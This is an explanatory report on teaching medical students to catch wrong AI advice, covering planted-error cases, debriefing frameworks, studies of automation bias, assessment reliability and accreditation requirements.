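Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin proposed DEFT-AI, which adapts an older framework for supervising trainees, in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025). They worry that clinicians who use AI may lose skills ("deskilling"), fail to develop them ("never-skilling"), or have wrong behaviour reinforced by its errors ("mis-skilling"). The steps below come from *Educational strategies for supervision of AI use*, a detailed summary published by HealthManagement, and from the framework's full name as given by Medical Brief.

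1. Diagnosis: the supervisor asks how the learner reached her conclusions, which AI tool she used, what she typed, whether she tested its reply with further questions, and whether it added to her thinking or replaced it.
2. Evidence: the learner gives the findings for and against her diagnosis, and says what she knows about the tool's limits. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of teaching slides, adds a question about whether she read the sources the AI cited and looked anything up herself.
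3. Feedback: the learner says what she missed, both in the medicine and in her use of the AI, and the supervisor responds to that.
4. Teaching: the supervisor reinforces the clinical skill and the AI skill that the case called for.
5. AI recommendation: the supervisor advises how to work with AI next time. For risky or uncertain tasks, the learner should be a "centaur", who divides the work and keeps the critical decisions. For well-defined, low-risk tasks she can be a "cyborg", who works with the AI throughout and refines its output.

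DEFT-AI works well with a live chatbot, because differences in students' prompts can explain why one got good advice and another did not. If the instructor scripted the recommendation, there are no prompts to discuss, and SEED is quicker to use. However, SEED starts from a disagreement with the AI, and the students who most need the debriefing may have agreed with it, such as a student who chose the wrong antibiotic herself before the tool recommended the same one. DEFT-AI still works for these students, because it asks for evidence whether or not they and the AI agreed.

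### Debriefing the methotrexate case with SEED

The questions below adapt SEED for a student who first chose cefalexin for the woman on methotrexate, then read the tool's fluent argument and switched.

| Stage | Questions for the student | What a good answer includes |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | What did you choose before you saw the advice, and what did you choose after it? Which sentence changed your mind? | A specific reason, such as the tool's point about the culture result |
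| Explore | Which facts about her did the tool use? Which page of her record did it not use? | The culture, kidney function and allergies, but not the medication list |
| Evaluate | If the tool were right, what would she gain over cefalexin? If it were wrong, what could happen to her? | Little or nothing to gain, and severe bone marrow suppression to risk |
| Decide | What will you prescribe, what will you write about overriding the tool, and what will you tell her? | Cefalexin, with methotrexate as the documented reason, and advice to mention methotrexate to anyone who prescribes for her |

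The Evaluate question is worth the most time. A student who compares the two outcomes can see that a modest doubt was enough to reject the tool's advice, because an equally good and safer drug was available.

If a student chose the wrong drug from the start, the instructor can use the patient's record to challenge her choice: "You and the tool agreed. Which page would have shown you that you were both wrong?" If she opens the medication list, sees methotrexate and still has no objection, she needs to be taught the pharmacology, and more talk about AI will not help her. The instructor should also ask a student who rejected the advice without opening the list why she rejected it.

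Heslin suggests questioning the AI about its reasons, as one might question a colleague. After a planted error, a live model may produce another fluent argument for the wrong drug and mislead the students again, so they should check any new reason against the record or the drug reference before they discuss it.

The instructor should then take a case in which the AI's advice was sound through the same four stages, preferably one in which several students rejected that advice. Heslin stresses that a disagreement does not show that either side has made an error, and debriefing only the planted case would give students the impression that the AI is wrong whenever they disagree with it.

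### Signs that a session has gone wrong

If nearly everyone catches the unannounced error, the class may be careful or may have heard about the case. The log helps the instructor tell which. Careful students also open the medication list in cases where the AI advice is sound, while students who expect a trick often become thorough only at the case they have heard about. The instructor can also ask students when they first suspected something. If they were suspicious before the session started, she should replace the case and not report the result as a success.

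If almost nobody catches the planted error, the instructor can look for the reason in the answers students gave before they saw the AI's advice. If most chose a safe drug and then abandoned it after seeing the advice, they showed the automation bias the session was designed to test for. If most were wrong from the start, the error was probably too hard to catch, or the evidence was in the wrong place. In that case, the instructor should tell the class, because students who could not have caught the error have been tricked in the way Brazil describes. The case then goes back to be piloted without AI.

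Students may also leave the session rejecting all AI advice, which is easy to mistake for vigilance. To detect this, the instructor can compare how often they reject sound recommendations in the six cases after disclosure with how often they did so in the first four. Some increase is likely because she has told them to expect errors. If students reject sound advice about as often as wrong advice, they have become distrustful of the tool but have not learned to check it.

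The instructor can end the session with a case in which the tool is right and most students' first answers are wrong, to help keep students from learning to reject its advice by default. The pilot without AI will show which cases most students get wrong. The instructor can then ask the students who rejected the advice which page of the record would have shown them that the tool was right.

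## Whether practice with planted errors makes learners better at catching them

The instructor wants to know whether students will catch an error a month later, when nobody has warned them. Catching two of the three errors planted after the disclosure may not show this, because the students knew by then that some of the advice was wrong. The most direct evidence comes from process control, where researchers have trained people with a faulty aid and then observed how they handled new faults. No published trial in medicine seems to have let trainees practise on wrong AI advice and then tested whether they caught more of it in later cases.

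### Missed alarms and false diagnoses

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on an earlier version of the simulated space capsule. It had a diagnostic aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The students first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On a second day they practised with the aid on ten faults, after the researchers had warned them all that it could fail and that they should cross-check it.

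For half of the students, the aid did not flag two of the ten practice faults. These students had to record every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute block how well they had done. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly during practice, so they knew only from the warning that it could fail.

The test lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

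| | Met missed alarms in practice | Only warned about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 18.2% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The figures for the first missed alarm are consistent with 2 of 11 students in one group and 8 of 10 in the other. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true gap could be much smaller. By the second missed alarm, the groups performed alike, probably because the students who had only been warned had learned from seeing the aid fail once during the test.

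The aid gave its false diagnosis last, after all the students had seen it miss two faults. Three-quarters of them followed it, and those who had practised with missed alarms did no better than the rest. That practice hadn't made students check diagnoses more. In the first nine faults, both groups had opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Students who rejected the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings in those earlier faults, while students who followed it had opened 49%.

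Bahner and colleagues also describe a companion study from 2006, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during practice. Students who saw these later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that the aid might fail. But they did not monitor the system more often when the aid gave no alert. In both studies, practice improved only the kind of checking that would have caught the practised failure.

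The 2008 experiment had only 11 or 12 students in each group, so it could have missed a useful amount of protection. Even if 6 of 11 students in one group had followed the false diagnosis, compared with 11 of 12 in the other, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The argument relies more on checking behaviour, which differed between the groups in the same way in both studies.

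For clinical cases, this suggests that a class that has practised on the commission version of the methotrexate case, where the tool recommends the wrong antibiotic, may be no better prepared for the omission version, where the tool gives no warning. A course should include both versions. Lectures can easily treat wrong recommendations and missing alerts as one topic ("AI makes mistakes"), which may be another reason they do little.

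Bahner and colleagues consider the separation partly good, because a faulty alarm does not prove that the diagnoses are faulty too. They contrast their result with earlier research in which distrust of one function spread to others. Students may find it harder to judge a chatbot's functions separately, because it gives diagnoses, doses and warnings in the same window and the same confident prose. Nobody has tested this with planted errors.

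### Reducing the bias without preventing it

These results seem to contradict the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote both. They are compatible if "prevent" means "remove completely", since nearly one student in five still overlooked a missed alarm after practice. The results also support the claim about instructions, because 80% of students were unprepared for the first missed alarm despite a clear warning. Similarly, a 20-hour course on AI did not stop the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* from being misled.

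But the review doesn't rule out a benefit from training. The best evidence for one is the later space-capsule experiment, in which students who had already seen one false diagnosis were much less likely to follow another. Reichenbach and colleagues split the results by how long the students had worked with the aid.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final false one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
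|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The protection looks complete after five correct diagnoses and almost gone after 20. It may wear off within two hours of good advice. The difference could also be chance, because the pattern depends on a few students, and those in the longer session who had seen a failure were still opening more of the necessary readings at the end. This extra checking did not measurably increase the time they took over each diagnosis.

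Even the students in that experiment who had never seen the aid fail opened 92% of the necessary readings, compared with about 60% in 2008. This may be partly because all of them had to pass a test of manual fault-finding before taking part. If so, some of what looks like a lack of vigilance in trainees is a lack of skill, and practice with planted errors will do little until they can manage the cases unaided.

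### Practice that teaches the error

The students in the space capsule found out that the aid had been wrong, either from the experimenter or from a red alarm that stayed on. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) tested learners who were never told whether their answers were right. They gave 86 first- and third-year medical students the tissue-sample task that Vicente and Matute later used to study warnings. Half of the students classified 60 samples with advice from an AI that was wrong on ten of them, all of the same kind. The other half worked alone. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

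| Samples | Students who had the AI | Students who worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the kind the AI got wrong, with its advice on screen | 35% | 1% |
| Errors on the same kind, after the AI was gone | 26% | 1% |
| Samples with equal numbers of both colours, labelled the way the AI's error pointed | 76% | 39% |
| Errors on all other samples, with the AI and then without it | 0%, then 0% | 1%, then 2% |

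Students who worked alone almost never made the AI's mistake, so it was easy to catch. Students who had the AI made it in about a third of the affected samples, and their error rate was still about three-quarters as high after the advice stopped. They also extended the mistake to samples that had no right answer. Students who made more errors with the AI tended to rate it as more helpful (correlation 0.74).

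Vicente and colleagues also report that good advice left a lasting benefit on the other samples, but that finding is much weaker. The difference is one or two percentage points, and judging by the statistics, the researchers seem to have counted each classification as independent, although each student made dozens. The harm is far too large for that possible error to matter.

The task required no clinical knowledge. The experiment also took place in one sitting, so it does not show whether the students would have repeated the error the next day. The result still strengthens the case for disclosing every planted error, but the evidence is indirect because no experiment has compared the same planted errors with and without disclosure.

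He, Li and Puranam (2025), in *Tool or Tutor?*, ran a field experiment on lung cancer diagnosis with 336 medical students and found that training with AI and working with AI each improved performance. These are overall results and may hide worse performance in cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

### Errors planted in health records

The closest medical evidence is older and involves no AI. Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues (2014), in *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues*, planted errors in the simulated electronic records of two intensive care patients. Each record contained 14 safety problems, such as an antibiotic dose too high for the patient's failing kidneys. Trainees had ten minutes to read a record and then presented the patient to a member of the research team, who counted the problems they had found.

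In a debriefing immediately afterward, the instructor went through what the trainee had missed and showed where the information was and how to display it, for example by graphing blood results over several days.

The 116 participants, from first-year residents to fellows (doctors in specialist training), found about 39% of the problems on their first attempt. The two records used in the exercise were equally hard. Twenty-five participants later repeated the exercise with the other record, and their average rose from 39.9% (between five and six problems) to about 63% (about nine). Three kinds of problem appeared in both records.

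| Problem | Found at first attempt | Found by people taking the exercise again |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic dose wrong for the kidneys | 21% | 48% |
| Major change in blood pressure or pulse over more than a day | 53% | 78% |
| Too much sedation | 22% | 47% |

The retest came at least a week later, and more than four weeks later for 20 of the 25 people. This makes the study the best evidence that the benefit of this type of practice lasts more than a few hours. The improvement was about the same for shorter and longer gaps, but the shorter-gap group had only five people, too few for a meaningful comparison.

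The study was not randomized. The 25 were the people who happened to be working in intensive care on another testing day, so they had also gained experience on the unit. Stephenson and colleagues argue that experience alone is an unlikely explanation, because the returning trainees did better (62%) than even the fellows did at first attempt (49%). That is a fair argument against experience, but it doesn't rule out familiarity, because the returning trainees knew that the record was full of planted problems and had an idea of what kind.

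How far this carries over to AI advice is uncertain. Finding an overdose that nobody has flagged resembles avoiding an omission error, but no software was supposed to flag it, so the trainees had nothing to over-rely on. They had also been asked to look for problems, as in an open detection task. The debriefing is perhaps the most useful part to copy, because it focused on where to find the evidence in the record, which students need to know to verify advice from any source.

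Few others have tried this. *The electronic health record as a teaching and learning tool*, a 2025 scoping review of residency training, found four studies that used simulated records, and only two of them, both from this line of work, asked residents to find safety problems. A related exercise, the "room of errors", stages hazards in a mock hospital room. In the 2026 study *Room of errors simulation for improving patient safety knowledge*, nursing students found 77.2% of the staged errors. They were better at spotting errors in prescriptions than hazards in the surroundings, such as soiled bedsheets, which they overlooked most often. They gained more in knowledge, attitudes and confidence than students who did not take part, but this does not show that they would find more errors in a second room, and greater confidence without greater skill would leave them worse off.

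### Changing the tool or the supervision instead

If practice gives only partial and specific protection, a hospital might do better to change what the clinician sees. The team that ran the Pakistani planted-error trial tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in three.

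Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations, and the other half also saw two cues. The first cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations. The second rated each recommendation with a number and a traffic-light colour, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

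If all of the gain came from the three flawed vignettes, it was about 15 points on each. In the team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by an average of 14 points over six vignettes, so the cues may have recovered about half of the loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and may have included different kinds of physicians.

The cues probably worked better here than they would on a ward. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text may make it too and rate it green. Physicians who had come to depend on the lights would then be trusting a second automated system too much. The trial also did not test how physicians performed once the lights were gone, so it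 does not show whether the cues taught them to catch errors on their own.

Making learners answer first is cheaper, but the Wuhan experiment and the skin-diagnosis study give little reason to expect it to protect them.

Most trainees will use AI under supervision. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, followed 372 Chinese medical students through 12 months of hospital rotations, in which they used diagnostic AI under senior doctors. Students who used it one standard deviation more at the start reported critical thinking about 0.24 standard deviations higher a year later, after adjusting for their earlier scores. Yang and colleagues attribute 38% of this association to growing AI literacy, although their estimates (0.142 out of 0.237) make it 60%.

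The students rated themselves on every measure, and the scales overlap. One question about AI use asked how far they critically evaluated the AI's recommendations before applying them, and one about critical thinking asked whether they systematically evaluated evidence before reaching a diagnosis. A student who thought herself rigorous would score well on both. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the students caught the AI's errors. All the students were supervised, so there was no way to tell whether supervision helped, and they do not claim that AI use caused the improvement.

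In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) compare Yang's study with Teng's trial, in which misleading explanations steered unsupervised students towards wrong answers. They suggest that supervision may explain the difference, but think that how students engage matters more, since Yang's students worked through real cases while Teng's read finished explanations. Both ideas are plausible. But the studies also differed in the students' stage of training, the length of exposure and the outcome, and self-ratings can rise while accuracy falls, so the results may not conflict.

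Yang and colleagues recommend that novices first learn about the AI's limits, and that advanced students carry out an "AI audit", in which they look for errors in AI diagnostic reports while a teacher observes. The audit is a form of planted-error practice that uses real AI errors instead of invented ones. It also fits the evidence better than supervision alone, because students see the AI make mistakes and a teacher is there to point them out.

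### The price in good advice rejected

Learners who get better at catching wrong advice may only have become more likely to reject any advice. Vicente and Matute note that seeing an AI fail early can leave people too reluctant to use it. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), found that examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Correct suggestions turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in only about 8%.

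The studies of practice provide little evidence on whether it makes learners too suspicious. Stephenson and colleagues counted the problems that trainees found, but not the harmless entries they may have wrongly flagged. The nudge trial's main result is a single average across sound and flawed advice. The issue hardly arises in the space capsule task, because a student who opens all the readings can tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one. Clinical evidence is often less clear, and a wary student who checks and remains unsure may reject sound advice to be safe.

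Suppose two classes each catch four out of ten wrong recommendations before practice and seven out of ten afterwards. The table also shows how each class responds to sound advice and how many decisions out of 100 would be right. It assumes that the tool is wrong one time in ten and that every rejection of sound advice leads to a wrong decision.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | Sound decisions out of 100 |
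|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes before practice | 40% | 10% | 1.0 | 85 |
| Class A after practice | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 88 |
| Class B after practice | 70% | 40% | 0.8 | 61 |

Class A has become better at telling good advice from bad. Class B has become more suspicious, and slightly worse at telling them apart.

A medical school can test whether practice helps within its ordinary timetable by giving half of a year group the planted-error session in the first month and the other half in the second. Just before the second half's session, everyone takes the same short set of new cases. These should mix sound advice with two planted errors, one of a kind used in the first session and one of a new kind, in an order that varies between students. The set should be part of another class, such as routine prescribing practice, because students who recognize the exercise will look for errors. If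 half of the unpractised students would follow a wrong recommendation and practice would cut that to 30%, detecting the difference takes about 95 students in each half. Schools with smaller year groups would need to combine two or three years, and should use the same cases each year.

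## Using the results to judge a learner or predict behaviour on the ward

A trial that splits a year group can show whether practice helps students on average. A school may also want to use the same cases to decide whether one student is safe to prescribe, or to estimate how often doctors will follow a tool's mistakes on the ward. Scores on the planted errors are not enough on their own for either purpose.

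### What a few cases show about one student

A student who catches two of three planted errors could plausibly catch anywhere from about 9% to 99% of such errors over a long run of similar cases. More cases narrow the range, but slowly. Every student in this table caught two-thirds of the errors.

| Errors caught | Plausible range for the student's true rate (exact 95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
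| 4 of 6 | 22% to 96% |
| 8 of 12 | 35% to 90% |
| 16 of 24 | 45% to 84% |
| 40 of 60 | 53% to 78% |

Extreme scores are more informative. A student who misses all six planted errors probably catches fewer than 46% of such errors. One who catches all six probably catches more than 54%, but may still miss nearly half.

The examination mix suggested earlier had 24 cases, six of them with wrong advice. With a pass mark of four out of six, a candidate who catches half of such errors would pass about 34% of the time, and one who catches 80% would fail about 10% of the time. With 24 errors and a pass mark of 16, the first candidate's chance of passing falls to about 8% and the second's chance of failing to about 4%. If a quarter of the cases contain errors, that examination would need 96 cases.

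### Why one case predicts another poorly

These calculations wrongly treat planted errors as interchangeable. A student who spots the methotrexate interaction because she has just finished a rheumatology placement may know nothing about the drugs in the next case.

Medical educators ran into this problem after they began testing clinical reasoning with paper simulations in the 1960s. The student worked through a patient's problem and earned or lost marks for each action. *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2019) reports that the correlation between a student's scores on different patient problems was only about 0.1 to 0.2. *Effectiveness of SNAPPS for improving clinical reasoning in postgraduates*, a randomized trial of a technique for presenting cases, gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. *Clinical Reasoning* points out that this inconsistency,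 which educators call content specificity, appears even between two problems with the same diagnosis.

The Spearman-Brown formula converts that correlation into the reliability of a whole examination, meaning how closely its scores would match those from another examination of the same length:

reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of cases and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.15, six wrong-advice cases give a reliability of about 0.51. High-stakes examinations commonly aim for 0.8, which would take 36 wrong-advice cases if r is 0.1 and 16 if r is 0.2. If one case in four contains wrong advice, the examination needs between 64 and 144 cases, or between five and twelve hours at five minutes each.

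Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for planted AI errors. Deference to a computer might be a steadier trait than clinical reasoning, and if so, fewer cases would be enough. Teng's trial gives some reason to doubt this, because its more persuasive misleading texts steered far more students than the others. A student's result therefore depended heavily on which text she read.

A second flaw in the paper simulations was that experts took different routes through the same simulated patient and disagreed about how much credit each step deserved. A verification score that rewards opening particular pages could have the same problem if two good doctors would check different things. Case writers can limit the risk by giving marks only for sources that every member of the expert panel considers necessary.

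### Whether to fail anyone

Three or four planted errors are too few to decide whether a student passes, but they are enough to start a conversation. A student who misses an error can be given more cases of the same kind and some supervised prescribing.

If a student prescribes penicillin to a patient who once collapsed after taking it, the mistake deserves a response before that student prescribes for real patients. An examiner might argue that the student should also fail, whatever the margin of error. But in a short examination, an equally careless classmate may have met a different case and passed, so failing only the first student would punish bad luck as much as carelessness.

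Spreading the cases out is more promising. A school could place two planted errors in each of six clinical rotations and read the 12 results alongside supervisors' direct observations. This resembles what van der Vleuten and Schuwirth call programmatic assessment, in which a school gathers information over time and uses it to guide learning and make decisions. They also cite evidence that learners engage less with feedback when the stakes are high, so a planted-error case that counts towards a grade may teach less in the debriefing.

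### Real mistakes by a fracture detector

Predicting behaviour on the ward differs from judging a learner because it concerns a group of doctors and a particular tool. Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, came closer to real use than most of the experiments described so far. Three residents in Leipzig read 1,672 sets of X-rays of injured children. One had three months' experience with children's X-rays, one had six months and one had two years. They knew each child's history and gave a first answer that they could not change, then saw the output of a commercial AI tool and answered again.

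The AI led residents to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of readings and abandon a right one in 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. The children and the software's mistakes were real, but the residents read old images without a time limit, and no child's treatment depended on their answers.

The 1.5% is a share of all readings, and the matching figure for the AI tool CORA is 2.3%. Dermatology physicians gave up 35.4% of their right answers when CORA wrongly contradicted them, but most of the gap between 35.4% and 1.5% comes from the different denominators.

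A rough conversion in the other direction is also possible. The fracture tool was wrong on about 13% of the X-ray sets. If all the harmful changes happened there, the residents gave up at least 12% of the right answers that the tool contradicted. If they were initially right on only half of those sets, they gave up about 23%. Both figures are lower than CORA's, but by less than a factor of twenty.

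The tool's uncertainty markers may explain part of the remaining difference. It put a question mark beside findings it rated as uncertain, including 90% of its false alarms. A planted error that sounds confident would not closely resemble this tool's false alarms, although it may resemble a chatbot's errors.

### Wrong heart readings in Swedish primary care

Only a study of patient records can show what doctors do outside an experiment. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, collected ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from 31 health centres in the first half of 2016. The ECG system's software had labelled 988 patients as having atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter. These rhythm disorders raise the risk of stroke, so doctors often treat them with anticoagulants. These drugs reduce clotting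 but can cause serious bleeding.

Experts re-read all 988 recordings and found that the software was wrong in 89 of them (9.0%). The records showed the primary care physician's own interpretation in 77 of these cases. The physicians had corrected the software's error in 41 and accepted it in 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants that they did not need. Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding in these patients' records, and five of the 12 later received the right diagnosis.

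The study had no group of physicians reading the same ECGs without the software, so it cannot show how many of the 36 mistakes the software caused. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomized trial that included this comparison. When the computer's reading was wrong, medical residents read 48% of ECGs correctly with it and 57% without it. Many of the ECGs that the computer misread were therefore hard for residents too. Still, without the software, a Swedish physician would have had to diagnose atrial fibrillation independently before prescribing an anticoagulant for it.

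Lindow and colleagues also cite earlier studies of how often physicians corrected wrong computer readings of heart rhythm.

| Setting | Wrong readings that physicians corrected |
|---|---|
| Primary care physicians, two simulated cases | 24% and 10% |
| Swedish primary care | 53% |
| A hospital study from 2004 | 76% |
| A later hospital study | 85% |

Physicians did worst in the simulation, but it included only two ECGs, and the researchers may have chosen difficult ones. The range from 53% to 85% in real care matters more to a hospital, because it shows that one real setting does not predict another very well either.

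### Why laboratory and ward rates differ

Several differences between an experiment and a clinic affect how often doctors follow wrong advice, and they do not all push the same way.

Real tools usually make fewer mistakes than simulated ones, which lowers the number of harmful decisions. But people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so doctors may catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. A tool's reliability can also vary between tasks. The Swedish software was wrong in 7% of its readings of atrial fibrillation and 34% of its readings of atrial flutter, so a physician who knew only the overall figure would have trusted the flutter readings too much.

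**Alertness.** Participants in a study know they are being watched, and they usually have one question to answer. In Sweden, about half of the patients with a wrong reading had come for a scheduled routine visit and only 3% had come because of palpitations, so heart rhythm was probably not the main concern for many of the physicians.

Physicians have reason to check advice more carefully when the patient is real, but fear of harm can also make them more likely to accept it. A physician who wrongly dismisses a computer's reading of atrial fibrillation may leave the patient at risk of a stroke, so accepting the reading can feel like the cautious choice.

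Most experiments make participants work alone. In the Swedish records, a cardiologist gave an opinion in nine of the cases, and all nine patients received a corrected diagnosis. This suggests that a trainee who knows when to phone a colleague could be safer than a solo test score implies. It doesn't prove that asking would have corrected the other patients' diagnoses, because physicians who ask for help may already doubt the reading.

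The residents in Leipzig could take as long as they liked, unlike a doctor in a busy emergency department. The pathology experiment with a ten-second countdown provides some evidence that time pressure increases reliance on AI.

Doctors on the ward also choose when to consult a tool and what to ask. WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025) describes an intensive care patient whose test pointed to one type of pneumonia. The patient's doctor, Raja-Elie Abdulnour, one of the physicians who proposed DEFT-AI, remembered that the patient had tested positive months earlier and had not improved on treatment for it. He asked an AI tool whether the new result could be a false positive, read its answer and references, and kept the patient on broader antibiotics. Later testing supported that decision. A planted-error case could test whether a student checks such an answer,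 but not whether she would think to ask the question.

A class's score therefore cannot be soundly converted into a rate for the ward. A hospital that wants the ward rate can use the Swedish method of collecting a tool's past recommendations, having experts identify the wrong ones, and looking up what the clinicians did. This takes more work as tools improve, because their mistakes are rarer. Lindow's team re-read 988 ECGs to find 77 usable mistakes. At the 3.4% error rate that reviewers found in the African primary-care tool, finding 77 would mean reviewing about 2,300 responses.

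### Whether planted errors still resemble real ones

The available figures on current tools come from narrow tasks. The African tool's 3.4% is from a March 2026 study of real consultations. CORA, also reported in 2026, was wrong in 12.5% of decisions on a set of dermatology questions. Case authors should not quote either figure as the error rate of clinical AI in general.

More is known about the kinds of mistake. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review of 53 studies, describes advice that reads fluently but is incomplete, fabricated or wrong for the local setting. For example, a reasonable-looking answer may conflict with a hospital's triage process or drug restrictions, and public chatbots sometimes leave out essential parts of resuscitation guidelines. The review gives no rates for these mistakes. The planted versions below are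 illustrations.

| How the advice fails | A planted version | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out a step | A sepsis plan that starts antibiotics without taking blood cultures first | The hospital's sepsis protocol |
| It ignores local rules | A recommendation for an antibiotic that the hospital restricts | The hospital's list of approved drugs |
| It invents support | A dose that the tool attributes to a guideline that does not contain it | The guideline |

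The first two, like the fluent argument in the methotrexate case, contain no false statement. They also need a local reference, so a case written for one hospital may not work at another.

As models improve, some planted errors will look dated. A current tool with access to the full record would probably not recommend amoxicillin to a patient with a documented penicillin allergy, but it could easily do so if the allergy appeared only in a letter the tool had not received. Mistakes caused by missing information should therefore stay realistic for longer than mistakes of medical knowledge. A case author can plant such a mistake by stating which parts of the record the tool was given. In the methotrexate case, the tool might have the laboratory results and the doctor's note but not the medication list, which would give the student a reason to open that list.

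The fracture study is another source of realistic errors, because the tool's mistakes clustered. More than half of its false alarms came from areas around children's growth plates, which can look like breaks. It also missed 8 of 25 subtle fractures at the outer side of the elbow, which can cause lasting damage if doctors miss them too. A teacher could build one case from each pattern, so that students learn where this tool tends to fail as well as the general habit of checking.

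An instructor can test whether a case is out of date by giving the same patient and record to the tool that students now use. If the tool repeatedly gives sound advice, the case may still be useful as a drill. But the instructor should not present the planted error as typical of the tool, or use the results to predict how often students will meet such an error at work.

### What schools and accreditors require

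Accreditors have started to require teaching about AI, but the main American standard leaves the method to schools. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits MD programmes in the United States. Its *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026), which takes effect on July 1, 2027, requires schools to teach students to understand "the appropriate use of artificial intelligence" in diagnosis and patient management. The document does not mention automation bias or planted errors. A draft of the following year's edition (2027) keeps the same wording.

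In Grenada, the Medical and Dental Council includes AI as a pilot element in its 2026 accreditation standards (GMDC, 2025).

According to AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, the share of medical schools in the United States and Canada with AI in the curriculum rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024. This teaching ranges from optional lectures to required courses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Clinical reasoning isn’t going away’*, which also reports that Hackensack Meridian School of Medicine in New Jersey set up a task force to decide what AI competency is and how to measure it. WBUR reported in December 2025 that Stanford had made AI training compulsory for all its medical students.

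National bodies are also writing guidance, which schools are free to ignore. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) has developed national AI competencies, which its *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* describes as a framework for safe, effective and responsible use. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in November 2025 to produce model learning objectives and teaching materials.

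Some recent proposals are closer to planted-error cases. *The New Gravity*, from October 2026, suggests assessing trainees by watching them use AI, having them document when they override it, and asking them to critique clinical reasoning written by AI. According to Politis' *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αλλάζει την Ιατρική*, Jesse Burk-Rafel and Robert Wachter argue in an October 2026 *JAMA* article that schools should teach "supervisory reasoning", the ability to judge an AI's suggestions independently and decide whether to accept them, change them or look for more information. Planted-error cases are an obvious way to practise that skill.

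A school that uses the cases for grading must also meet the LCME's general rules on assessment, which include telling students the learning objectives of every required course. An objective such as "Checks current medicines before accepting a recommendation" satisfies that rule without revealing which case contains the error. If a result could stop a student from advancing or graduating, the school must disclose the evidence and let the student respond and appeal. A student who appeals would therefore see the planted errors she missed, and the school would need new ones for the next examination.
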